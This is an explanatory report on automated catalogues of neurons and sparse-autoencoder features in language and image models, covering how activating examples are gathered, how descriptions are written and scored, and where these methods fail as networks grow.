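# Automated indexes of neurons in large neural networks: how they are built and searched, and where they fail as networks grow

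## What an index of neurons contains

An index of neurons is a searchable catalogue of the internal units of a neural network. Each entry covers one unit and contains some inputs that activate it, a short description in ordinary language of what those inputs have in common, and usually a score for how well the description predicts when the unit is active. Research groups use language models to write and score the descriptions because a large network has far more units than people could examine one by one. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

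Researchers want such a catalogue because they can learn only so much from a model's outputs. OpenAI pointed out in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023) that it might be hard to tell from the outputs alone whether a model uses biased rules of thumb or engages in deception. If researchers knew what the individual parts respond to, they could look for the relevant ones. Describing neurons by hand is slow. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a research laboratory, had an expert describe 100 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. This took six hours, or about 3.6 minutes a neuron. At that pace, describing all 458,752 of the model's neurons would take some 27,500 hours, or nearly fourteen years of full-time work, and the model is small by current standards. The specimen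 entry below comes from the Transluce team's automatic index of that model.

### Neurons and other units

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this list has the name *residual stream*, and every layer adds something to it. A layer has two parts: an attention block, which moves information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard form of the MLP:

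$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one token, a list of numbers. The matrix $W_1$ and the constants $b_1$ turn it into a longer list, typically four times as long (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*). The function $\sigma$ then acts on each number in that list separately. In the original transformer, $\sigma$ replaced negative numbers with zero. $W_2$ turns the result back into a list of the original length, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

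A *neuron* is one position in the long middle list, and its *activation* is the number at that position for a given token. A text of 95 tokens yields 95 activations for every neuron, each of which depends on the token and everything before it. The same word can activate a neuron strongly in one sentence and not at all in another. In the formula, a row of $W_1$ determines what makes a neuron active, and a column of $W_2$ determines what it then adds to the residual stream.

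Some studies use the positions of the MLP's output list instead. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that because $\sigma$ acts on the middle list one number at a time, training tends to line up meaningful patterns with single positions there, an effect they don't expect in the output list. They looked for the smallest set of units that reproduces a model's choice between singular and plural verbs, and needed about a hundred times fewer units from the middle list than from the output list.

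Llama models use a variant in which the activation is a product of two weighted sums:

$$\text{activation} = \mathrm{SiLU}(u\cdot h)\times(v\cdot h)$$

The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If the first sum is 3, SiLU turns it into about 2.86, and multiplying by a second sum of 2 or −2 gives an activation of about 5.7 or −5.7. If the first sum is −3, SiLU gives −0.14, and the activation stays small for any moderate second sum. A Llama neuron can therefore be strongly active in two directions, which may have different meanings. Choi and colleagues show a neuron whose most negative activations occur on texts about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, and whose most positive ones occur on texts that mention the Eastern Sierra and beers from the east coast. Transluce describes the two directions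 separately, so its 458,752 neurons have 917,504 descriptions.

Some neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. For example, Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on texts with no biblical content. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons, so that every neuron helps represent many concepts.

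A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is an *SAE feature* with its own activation, and the number of features is the *dictionary size*. Researchers can index SAE features instead of neurons, hoping that each feature has a single meaning. This report uses *unit* to mean either a neuron or an SAE feature.

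### One entry, field by field

The example in the table is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that Choi and colleagues use to introduce their index. It relates to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learning system improves by trial and reward. The address and promoted tokens come from other units and only show the format.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Unit address | Layer, number within the layer and sign, as in L23/N8079- |
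| Activating examples | A request for a Python function that computes an upper confidence bound in reinforcement learning, with the start of the reply; a list of settings for Q-learning, beginning with the learning rate; a sentence on off-policy temporal-difference learning for steering a vehicle |
| Automatic description | "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning (e.g., "off-policy", "learning", "confidence rate")" |
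| Score of that description | 0.83 |
| A human's description, for comparison | Terms related to reinforcement learning, among them efficiency, policy, training and outcome measures (score 0.74) |
| Tokens the unit promotes | Output tokens with a number for each, as in "description 0.47, analysis 0.41" |

The address in the table refers to the negative activations of neuron 8079 in layer 23 (counting from zero). The address of an SAE feature must also include the autoencoder's name, since researchers can train any number of autoencoders on the same layer. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts index entries for many models, lists one Llama-3.1-8B feature under layer 31, then the autoencoder's name, then the number 3841.

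*Activating examples* are texts on which the unit is active. An entry normally shows the *top* activating examples, which have the highest activations in the whole collection. Some catalogues give only these examples. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons*, for instance, offers a viewer for text snippets that strongly activate each neuron, such as a neuron that responds to the concept of derivatives, and leaves visitors to find the pattern themselves.

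The score is the correlation between the neuron's real activations and a second model's predictions of them. The second model uses the description to predict, token by token, how active the neuron will be on texts that were not used to write the description. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. The two descriptions of the specimen name the same subject, but their scores differ by 0.09. This is presumably due to the examples after the general phrase, since the scoring model has to make predictions for individual words. The comparison also slightly favored the automatic procedure, which wrote 25 candidates for each neuron and kept the best, while the human wrote about three on average.

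A score of 0.83 is higher than typical. Across the 100 neurons in the comparison, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. In OpenAI's earlier index of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored 0.8 or more.

The last field describes the neuron's output, the column of $W_2$ that it adds to the residual stream. At the end of the network, a final matrix turns the residual stream into a number for every token in the vocabulary, and tokens with higher numbers are more likely to come next. Applying that matrix directly to the neuron's column, skipping the layers in between, gives a list of the tokens whose numbers the neuron raises and lowers most. This shortcut is called the *logit lens*. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *ADAG* that people who label neurons by hand rely on this list and on the top activating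 examples.

Sometimes the list of promoted tokens agrees with the description. Neuronpedia describes one SAE feature as "phrases that convey detailed descriptions and analyses", and the tokens the feature promotes most are "description", "analysis" and "account". But for another SAE feature, described as relating to reinforcement learning from human feedback, Neuronpedia lists "anim", "setDisplay" and ".drawImage", which are fragments of code for drawing on a screen. None has a value above 0.07. Either this feature affects the output through later layers, which the shortcut ignores, or it has very little effect. The entry doesn't show which. It also gives the activation density, the share of tokens on which the unit is active. For this feature, it is 0.016%, about one token in 6,000.

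### Four steps to build and use an index

Different researchers follow much the same procedure. The network under study is the *subject model*, and the texts or images researchers run through it are the *probe dataset*.

1. Collect. Run the probe dataset through the subject model and keep, for every unit, the excerpts with the highest activations. Transluce used chat logs and web pages, and the excerpts it stored take up 427 GB according to Transluce's *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, the guide to its code.
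2. Describe. Show a unit's excerpts to a language model, the *explainer*, and ask for a short *description* of what sets the unit off.
3. Score. Give the description to a *scorer*, a model that predicts the unit's activations from it on other texts, and compare the predictions with the real values.
4. Search. Store everything so that users can look up units by the meaning of their descriptions, or start from something the model did and find the units that had a part in it.

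Gaps in an early step carry through to the later ones. Suppose the specimen neuron also responds to a phrase used in tenancy contracts, but the probe dataset contains no such contracts. The activating examples will then include none, so the explainer is unlikely to mention them. Scoring won't reveal the omission either if the test texts come from the same dataset, as they did at Transluce, where the researchers split one collection into parts. The description still gets its high score, and a user who searches the index for contracts won't find the neuron.

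### Three claims in one entry

People take an entry to mean quite different things, and much of the dispute over these indexes comes from sliding between them:

- The unit is active on these inputs.
- The unit is active on all inputs of this kind, and only on them.
- The unit makes the network behave in this way.

The specimen neuron is active on the Q-learning excerpt, and anyone with the model can repeat that measurement. The entry doesn't cover texts outside the probe dataset, some of which might activate the neuron more strongly than any excerpt it contains.

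Most people would read the description as the much stronger claim that the neuron is active on all and only texts about reinforcement learning. That claim is false if the neuron is inactive on some of those texts or active on texts about something else. For example, the phrase "learning rate" in the Q-learning excerpt is common in every branch of machine learning, and the three excerpts don't show whether the neuron would also respond to it in a text about training an image classifier. The score of 0.83 is weaker evidence for the claim than one might expect. Choi and colleagues scored descriptions on sets of 25 excerpts, of which 20 were also top activating examples, taken from a fresh part of the dataset, and only five were random. The random excerpts penalise a description that is too broad, but the test would hardly ever include a passage on reinforcement learning that leaves the neuron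 entirely inactive.

Claims about how a neuron affects the model's behaviour have to be tested by changing its activation and watching the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might be signalling that the next word should start with a capital letter or might be counting sentences. The activating examples, the description and its score would be identical in both cases. This is why Barez and colleagues would say that a neuron stands for the concept "blue" only if, besides being active where the word occurs and near zero elsewhere, it shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when someone manipulates it.

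Arora and colleagues ran such a test on the neuron L23/N8079-, whose description in Transluce's index concerns the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied this one neuron's activation by factors between 0 and 2. In most cases, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron therefore helps the model name a capital, which a description of the texts that activate it could not have shown. Six other neurons, with descriptions related to states and statehood, looked just as relevant to the Dallas question, and the attribution method, which estimates each neuron's contribution to the output, had also selected them. But scaling those six together in the same experiments did not change the model's top answer.

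## Collecting the inputs that activate each unit

The first step in building an index, collecting activating examples for every unit, is a long search, and the pipeline can't keep everything it computes. Llama-3-8B has 458,752 neurons, so at two bytes per number every token of text produces about 0.9 megabytes of activations. Ten million tokens, a small collection in this field, would produce over 9 terabytes. The usual solution is to keep a running list for each unit and discard the rest along the way:

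1. Give every unit an empty list with room for *k* entries.
2. Run a batch of excerpts through the model and find each unit's highest activation in each excerpt.
3. If the list still has room, or if the new activation is higher than the lowest one on it, add the activation together with the excerpt's position in the dataset. If the list is now too long, drop the lowest entry.
4. Continue to the end of the dataset, then look up the texts at the stored positions.

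Suppose *k* is 3 and a neuron's list holds the activations 7.1, 6.4 and 5.0. An excerpt that reaches 5.8 replaces the 5.0, and a later one that reaches 5.5 changes nothing. With 32 entries per neuron, the lists for all of Llama-3-8B contain 14.7 million pairs of numbers, which take up a little over 100 megabytes at eight bytes a pair.

An excerpt's rank depends only on its highest activation, because a text that repeats one word many times could otherwise fill a whole list. Choi and colleagues ranked excerpts this way for Transluce's index, and *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) also includes each text only once per list.

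The lists of top examples leave out most of what the search found, including how often the unit was active, what activated it moderately, and which similar texts left it inactive. Some pipelines keep part of this information. For GPT-2 XL, OpenAI stored the top examples along with random samples from several activation levels, a completely random sample, and basic statistics, according to the data guide reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.

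Sampling across activation levels takes slightly more work than keeping the top *k*, because what counts as a high or low activation for a given unit isn't known in advance. SAE features make this easier because nearly all their activations are exactly zero. In the autoencoders indexed in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), typically fewer than 60 features are active on any one token, so for an autoencoder with 131,000 features, 10 million tokens yield around half a billion non-zero activations out of 1.3 trillion in total. A pipeline can store all of these, sort each feature's activations by size, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles) and draw the same number of examples from each, a method called *stratified sampling*. A Llama neuron, by contrast, has a small non-zero activation on almost every token, so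 there is much more to store and no natural threshold between active and inactive.

### Catalogues of activating examples

OpenAI Microscope, released in April 2020, is what OpenAI described as a collection of visualizations of every significant layer and neuron in eight vision models. OpenAI gave every neuron its own web link, which lets researchers check each other's claims. If someone claims that a neuron in the model InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector, anyone can open the pages for all three neurons and look. Producing images for a whole network can take hundreds of GPU hours, and OpenAI hoped that sharing them would spare other groups that computation.

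Each Microscope page shows activating examples, the pieces of training images that produce a unit's largest activations (Synced, 2020). Microscope also plots how units respond to families of synthetic images (InfoQ, 2020). Each page also includes an image made by *feature visualization*, which doesn't need a probe dataset. A program generates an artificial image and adjusts it until the unit's activation is as high as possible. This works because the program can change a pixel by a tiny amount and see whether the activation rises. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and early attempts to adapt the method to language models mostly failed. Catalogues of language models therefore rely on whatever texts their makers happened to run.

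Neuroscope, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda released in 2022, is a website with a page for every neuron in a range of GPT-style language models. Each page shows the 20 texts that activated the neuron most. For instance, one neuron in a single-layer model is active on the word "the" after "love", in what look like comments on arts and crafts blogs. Readers can easily misjudge how general such a pattern is. If most of the fiction in the probe dataset is romance, a neuron that responds to all fiction will look like a romance neuron, and a different dataset might lead to another interpretation.

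The Llama-3-8B catalogue with the "derivatives" neuron is larger. Meta had not released the model's training data, so the catalogue uses 4 million segments of 128 tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. It keeps 32 snippets for each neuron, more than 14 million in all, and collecting them took about 12 hours on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. Some neurons in lower layers respond to one word or part of a word. A neuron in layer 15 responds to the idea of removing something to relieve a bad situation, and one in layer 24 responds to discussions of highly intelligent and successful people.

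Each snippet in that catalogue is 64 tokens long, with the activating token in the middle. The text after this token can't have affected the activation, because these models process text from left to right, but it shows what came next, which is useful if the neuron helps to predict the next word. Unlike the procedure above, the catalogue ranks segments by the activation at one fixed position, the 96th token, rather than by the highest activation anywhere in the segment. This gives every snippet the same amount of preceding text, but it also means that each neuron's list draws on only 4 million activations, although the model processed 512 million tokens.

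### Gated neurons need more than one list

Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope because they thought existing tools handled newer models badly. Llama and many other recent models use *gated* neurons, whose activation is the SiLU of one weighted sum, multiplied by a second weighted sum. Since this product can be positive or negative, Transluce keeps two lists for each neuron, one for the most positive activations and one for the most negative. Gerstner and Schütze argue that two lists are too few, because a positive activation can come from two positive sums or two negative ones, and the texts that produce each case may have nothing in common. GLUScope keeps a separate list of 16 examples for each of the four sign combinations and counts how often each combination occurs.

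One index comes from running OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts from Dolma, the model's public training data. The texts total slightly over 20 million tokens, and the run took about five days on one A100, though more efficient code might shorten that. The published data cover every neuron, but the website shows only a few selected ones. The main example is neuron 9634 in the last layer, whose output weights raise the probability of the word "again".

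| First sum | Second sum | Activation | What the strongest examples have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive | No obvious pattern |
| positive | negative | negative | The next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| negative | positive | negative | No obvious pattern |
| negative | negative | positive | "Again" is the next word or a plausible one, as after "once" |

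Only the last row clearly fits the neuron's output, and a list of top activations would contain none of its examples. The highest activation with two negative sums is 1.58, compared with 3.48 for two positive sums. This is because SiLU never goes below about −0.28. When the first sum is negative, the activation reaches 1.58 only if the second sum is −5.7 or lower, whereas SiLU has no upper limit when the first sum is positive. Ranking by size therefore disadvantages examples with a negative first sum in every gated neuron of this type, whether or not they are the informative ones.

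The weights alone would have been misleading too. This neuron's two sets of input weights are very similar, so Gerstner and Schütze expected the two sums to have the same sign most of the time, which would make the activation positive. But when they ran the texts, 67.7% of activations had a positive first sum and a negative second one. The row with "again" accounted for 17.3%. They chose this neuron to demonstrate the tool, though, and don't say how many other neurons have a clear pattern hidden in one of the weaker combinations. If there are many, Transluce's pairs of descriptions miss those patterns.

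### The strongest examples or the whole range

A unit's top examples show its strongest activations, which become less typical of the unit as more text is run. For example, the SAE feature on reinforcement learning from human feedback described earlier is active on about one token in 6,000. In 10 million tokens it is active about 1,600 times, so its top 40 examples are the highest 2.5% of its activations. In a billion tokens, the top 40 would be the highest 0.025%.

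Choi and colleagues used top examples because earlier researchers had often learned something useful from them. But they found some model behaviours that depended on neurons at lower activations, and they warn that their descriptions might not cover such cases.

In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared several ways of choosing examples for SAE features of GPT-2. It gave the explainer the top 10, 20 or 40 examples, a sample from the top 200, a sample from all activating examples, or a mixture of the last two. Descriptions based on the top examples alone were too narrow and did worse on texts where the feature was only weakly active.

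Paulo and colleagues, also mostly at EleutherAI, repeated the comparison on more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Their scorer read a description of a feature and judged which of 200 excerpts activated it. Half did, ten from each decile, so guessing would be right half the time. The median accuracy was 0.72 with top examples and 0.74 with either random or stratified samples. When the scorer judged whether the right tokens were highlighted, the figures were 0.73 for top examples, 0.76 for random samples and 0.77 for stratified ones.

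These gaps are small. With random sampling, the middle half of the features scored between 0.62 and 0.84 on the first test, so accuracy depends far more on the feature than on the sampling method. The tests also drew their excerpts evenly from all deciles, which favours descriptions based on the same kind of sample. A third test used a small model to compare the meaning of the description with that of each excerpt, and there top examples scored highest, with 0.70 against 0.66 and 0.68.

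Individual features can differ much more, and in both directions. For one feature, the top examples led the explainer to describe the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given examples from the whole range, it also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and accuracy on the first test rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The feature apparently responds to a string of letters as much as to a concept, but this shows only in its weaker activations. For another feature, the top examples produced a description about food, often leftovers, with an accuracy of 0.89. A random sample from the whole range produced a vague description about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, with an accuracy of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Paulo and colleagues report that stratified samples can also produce descriptions too broad to mean much.

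Whether to include a unit's weak activations depends on what causes them. Leaving them out makes the description too narrow if they come from further cases of the same pattern, as with "Buffy", but including them obscures the pattern if they are mostly noise. EleutherAI found that weak activations tend to have less to do with a feature's apparent meaning, especially in autoencoders with few features. No single sampling rule will suit every unit, so it makes sense to store both kinds of examples, as OpenAI did for GPT-2 XL, and decide which to use in the next step.

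### How much text a rare unit needs

A pipeline doesn't need many examples per unit. Paulo and colleagues found that accuracy on the first test rose from 0.71 with 10 examples to 0.74 with 40, and was no better with 60. But finding even 40 can take a lot of text. A unit that is active on one token in a million will yield about 40 activations in 40 million tokens. Collecting 40 separate excerpts takes more text still, because activations tend to cluster. A single article on the right subject may contain a dozen activations, and a pipeline that keeps one example per text will keep only one of them.

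Paulo and colleagues collected activations on 10 million tokens and counted how many features of Gemma 2 9B had too few examples. They compared two autoencoders, with dictionary sizes of about 16,000 and 131,000, and two probe datasets, RedPajama-v2 and the Pile. RedPajama-v2 is a large collection of web text. The Pile also includes sources such as code and scientific papers, and is closer to the autoencoders' training data.

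| Dictionary size | Probe dataset | Tokens per text | Active 200 times or fewer | Never active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | 30% | 15% |
| 131,000 | The Pile | 256 | 15% | 1% |
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 | not reported | 5% |
| 16,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | about 10% | not reported |

The percentages are averages per layer. In the first row, 15% is nearly 20,000 features in each layer for which the search found no examples. Switching to the Pile reduced that to about 1,300 without using more tokens. The features in the fourth column that did activate are less of a problem, since 200 activations in 10 million tokens would be ample for writing a description. But many had far fewer, and Paulo and colleagues excluded all features with fewer than 200 activations from some of their later experiments.

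For active features, descriptions had a similar median accuracy whether the examples came from RedPajama (0.74) or the Pile (0.76). The choice of dataset mainly affected which features could have an entry. Users of the index can't detect these gaps from the average score, because missing features don't lower it.

Paulo and colleagues take the difference between the autoencoders as a sign that the larger one learned more dataset-specific features. The larger autoencoder still has many more usable features. On RedPajama, about 92,000 of its features per layer were active more than 200 times, compared with about 15,000 in the smaller one.

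In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Elena Voita and colleagues found that in some layers of a model with 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. They called these neurons dead, but noted that either nothing can activate them or they respond to patterns too rare to appear in the collection.

More text can narrow this down but never settle it. If activations were independent of each other, the chance of seeing none in $N$ tokens would be

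$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$$

Gerstner and Schütze adopted a sample size of 20 million tokens from this study. In a sample of that size, a neuron that is active on average once per 20 million tokens would have a 37% chance of never activating. The chance falls to 5% for a neuron that is active about once per 7 million tokens. Because activations cluster, the real chances of seeing no activation are higher than these figures.

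Some indirect evidence suggests that many of the silent neurons respond to patterns too rare to appear in the dataset. Voita and colleagues found that the layers with the most dead neurons were also those where the remaining neurons activated least often. One would expect this if neurons in those layers generally respond to rarer patterns, because the dataset would then lack more of the patterns that activate them. Larger models also had more dead neurons, and their live neurons activated less often, so a dataset that was big enough for a small model may leave more gaps in the index of a large one.

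### The effect of context length

The third row of the table shows that the same amount of text can activate more features if the pipeline cuts it into longer pieces. The share of features in the larger dictionary that were never active fell from 15% with 256-token pieces to 5% with 1,024-token pieces, the length the autoencoders' developers had used in training. A token in a 256-token piece has on average only about 128 tokens before it, so a feature that responds to something like the second mention of a person introduced several paragraphs earlier has little chance of being active.

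Longer texts also contain positions that short ones lack, and a few units respond to position alone. This probably explains little of the difference, since EleutherAI found that such features made up less than 0.1% of any layer in GPT-2.

Other units hardly need context. EleutherAI took features that were active on only a few different tokens and placed those tokens among 19 random ones. In the early layers of GPT-2, a substantial share of the features stayed active there. Short texts are enough to find examples of these features, so an index built on short texts will cover them better than features that depend on a longer passage.

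Most catalogues have used short texts. Transluce's excerpts are at most 95 tokens long, including the 30-token standard opening that Llama's chat format puts before a conversation. This leaves at most 65 tokens of web text, which the model receives as if a user had typed it. Neurons in the Llama-3-8B catalogue had 95 tokens of preceding text. GLUScope allows up to 1,024 tokens per text, although its texts average fewer than 450.

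A pipeline can also cut texts a second time, after collecting the activations. Paulo and colleagues ran texts of 256 tokens through the model but gave the explainer only 32 tokens around each activation. If a feature is active because of something 100 tokens earlier, the excerpt leaves out the cause. They expected their pipeline to describe such features poorly. Longer excerpts would require using fewer of them or paying for a more capable explainer.

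## Writing a description for each unit

After collecting the examples that activate a unit, the pipeline describes what they have in common. The earliest automatic methods choose a word from a fixed list. Later methods combine words from such a list, search beyond it, or have a language model write a sentence. Freer descriptions can express more but are harder to check. For a fixed list, people have already marked where each concept appears in a set of images or texts, but nobody has marked all the places where a newly written sentence applies.

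### Choosing from a fixed list

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) matched the units of image classifiers to a list of visual concepts. They merged several labelled image collections into one dataset, Broden, which covers 584 kinds of object and 234 parts of objects, as well as scenes, materials, textures and 11 colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so they mark where in a picture an object such as a lamp appears. The units belong to convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position of an image, so each unit has a grid of activations for an image instead of a single number.

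The procedure works as follows for each unit:

1. Run every image in Broden through the network and record the unit's activations.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For every concept, compare the marked pixels with those that carry the concept's label.
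5. Give the unit the label with the greatest overlap, if that overlap is above 0.04.

The measure of overlap is *intersection over union* (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|}$$

$M$ is the set of pixels marked for the unit across the dataset, and $L$ is the set of pixels labelled with the concept. Suppose the dataset has a million pixels, so $M$ contains 5,000. If 8,000 pixels have the label "lamp" and 2,000 of those are also in $M$, the union contains 5,000 + 8,000 − 2,000 = 11,000 pixels. The IoU is 2,000/11,000, or about 0.18, and the unit counts as a lamp detector.

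An IoU of 0.04 is a low threshold. If lamps covered only 5,000 pixels in this example, an overlap of 385 pixels would be enough, and over 92% of the area where the unit activates strongly could be something other than a lamp. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but hardly affects which networks have more of them. This supports using the method to compare networks, which was their purpose, but it doesn't show whether a particular label is right.

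The fixed threshold also limits which concepts can be used as labels. Suppose sky covers 200,000 of the million pixels. Even if all 5,000 marked pixels show sky, the IoU is 5,000/200,000, or 0.025, which is too low for the unit to get the label. No concept that covers more than about an eighth of the pixels can pass, so a unit that responds to something very common will get a narrower label or none.

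Bau and colleagues had people check the labels for a network trained to recognise places. The raters saw 15 images per unit, with the most active patches highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Units in early layers tend to respond to simple shapes and textures, and Broden had suitable words for only a minority of them. For one unit in a middle layer, a person had written "horizontal lines" and the automatic label was "crosswalk". Crosswalks have horizontal lines, but a reader of the index would think the unit detects road markings.

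A unit with poor overlap may therefore have no clear meaning, or it may have one that the list doesn't include. Bau and colleagues warn that their method works only as well as the underlying dataset.

They also tested whether it makes sense to label single units. They replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those units, which together carry exactly the same information. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, so at least in this network, single units correspond to nameable concepts far better than random mixtures do.

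### Combining concepts from the list

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps the threshold and the overlap formula but joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For example, one unit in an image classifier gets the description "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

With 1,105 concepts, there are more than 10^30 such formulas containing ten concepts, far too many to try them all. Mu and Andreas used a *beam search*, which starts with the ten best single concepts, attaches every concept in the list to each of them in every permitted way, and keeps the ten best results for the next round. If there are three ways to attach a concept (AND, OR, AND NOT), a round tests about 33,000 formulas. The search can miss the best formula if all its shorter versions score poorly.

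In the last convolutional layer of a network trained on scenes, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Some increase is automatic, because a longer formula gives the search more ways to fit the same images, but some formulas also correct a mistake. The best single label for one unit was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, because it was the closest single concept to sports grounds in general. The unit's ten-concept formula has an IoU of 0.17 and includes pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but excludes football fields.

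Mu and Andreas then read the formulas for 128 units. They judged that 88 units had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 responded to at least some unrelated concepts. But for 28 of the 88, the words in the formula had no obvious connection, and the common element was visible only in the pictures. For example, the things listed in the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all have vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label. A formula can describe an unlabeled concept indirectly by listing things that contain it, but someone who searches the index for rails won't find the unit.

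A high overlap can also be uninformative. Mu and Andreas applied their method to a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The concepts included the common words and parts of speech in each sentence. Some formulas describe simple rules of thumb, such as "man" appearing in the first sentence but not in the second. Another neuron's formula requires a noun in the first sentence and the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second. Its IoU is 0.586, several times higher than typical values for the image network. But nearly every pair of sentences would satisfy this formula, so it has a high overlap with any neuron that is active most of the time. Mu and Andreas list this neuron as unclear.

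### Searching beyond the list

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, use a fixed list only as a starting point. Their method also describes neurons in image models, but it replaces labelled photos with artificial ones. A text-to-image model can produce pictures of almost anything, so the method can test labels for which no one has collected examples. For each neuron, it proceeds as follows:

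1. Measure the neuron's activation on photos from 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Put the five best category names on a scoreboard, with five random ones for variety.
2. Give a language model the names and scores, and ask for one new label that might score higher.
3. Generate five pictures of the new label with varied lighting and camera angles.
4. Run the pictures through the subject model and add the neuron's mean activation to the scoreboard as the label's score.
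5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then ask for one more label that sums up the top three. The highest-scoring label on the board becomes the description.

Zaigrajew and colleagues give the full record for one neuron in a network trained on scenes:

| Step | Label | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | Dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | Barbell | 0.62 |
| 1 | Parallel bars | 0.35 |
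| 2 | Flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | Weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | Bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | Weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | Iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | Heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | Dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | Barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | Weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | Table-based exercise | 0.66 |

The search reached "weightlifting" on its third attempt, and no later proposal scored nearly as well. Three of the ten proposals were wasted because they repeated entries on the initial scoreboard, which the instructions forbid.

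The label "weightlifting" also doesn't explain why "pool table" was the best starting label. Pool tables activate this neuron more than dumbbells do, and a flat surface can't be the reason, since that label scored only 0.11. The neuron may respond to two unrelated things. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search tends to follow the highest-scoring path and neglect the others. The scoreboard still contains "pool table", but an index that stores only the winning label would omit it.

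The language model in this loop receives names and numbers but no pictures, so it can find a shared visual property only if the names suggest it. The pictures can also mislead, because the generator adds things that usually accompany the label. Pictures of weightlifting presumably show gyms, and a network trained to recognise places might be responding to the room. To check for this, Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image editor to remove the labelled object from photos while keeping the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the activations of two neurons close to zero. But the editor didn't always remove the object completely and sometimes changed other things, so a person needs to check each pair of images.

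On average, a label from the language model was the best one for 25% of neurons, and an ImageNet category remained the best for the rest. One test measures how often a generated picture of the label activates the neuron more than a random photo does. The search raised the average score on this test from 0.90 with the best starting label to 0.95. Another test measures the correlation between the neuron's activations on real photos and how well the label fits each photo, according to a separate image-and-text model. The search raised this average only from 0.045 to 0.047. The new labels are evidently better names for what activates a neuron most strongly, which is what the search maximises, but they are hardly better at describing the neuron's behaviour on ordinary photos.

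The search still depends on its starting list. When the list contained nothing related to a neuron's pattern, the search failed to find that pattern, as happened with a neuron that responds to graduation attire.

### One description from a language model

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a far less capable model. For each neuron, GPT-4 read excerpts on which the neuron was active and wrote a short description of the pattern, without using a list or a search. GPT-4 also scored the descriptions.

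Only about one neuron in 300 received a description that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly, that most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to understand many interesting ones. The low scores were partly due to the explainer, since more capable explainers scored higher and humans still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. The neurons themselves were also hard to describe. Training the subject model with a different activation function improved the scores, and OpenAI suspected that some neurons combine many concepts or represent something people have no word for. Even a perfect explainer would need more than a short sentence to describe a neuron that combines many concepts, and it might have no usable words for a concept that people have not named.

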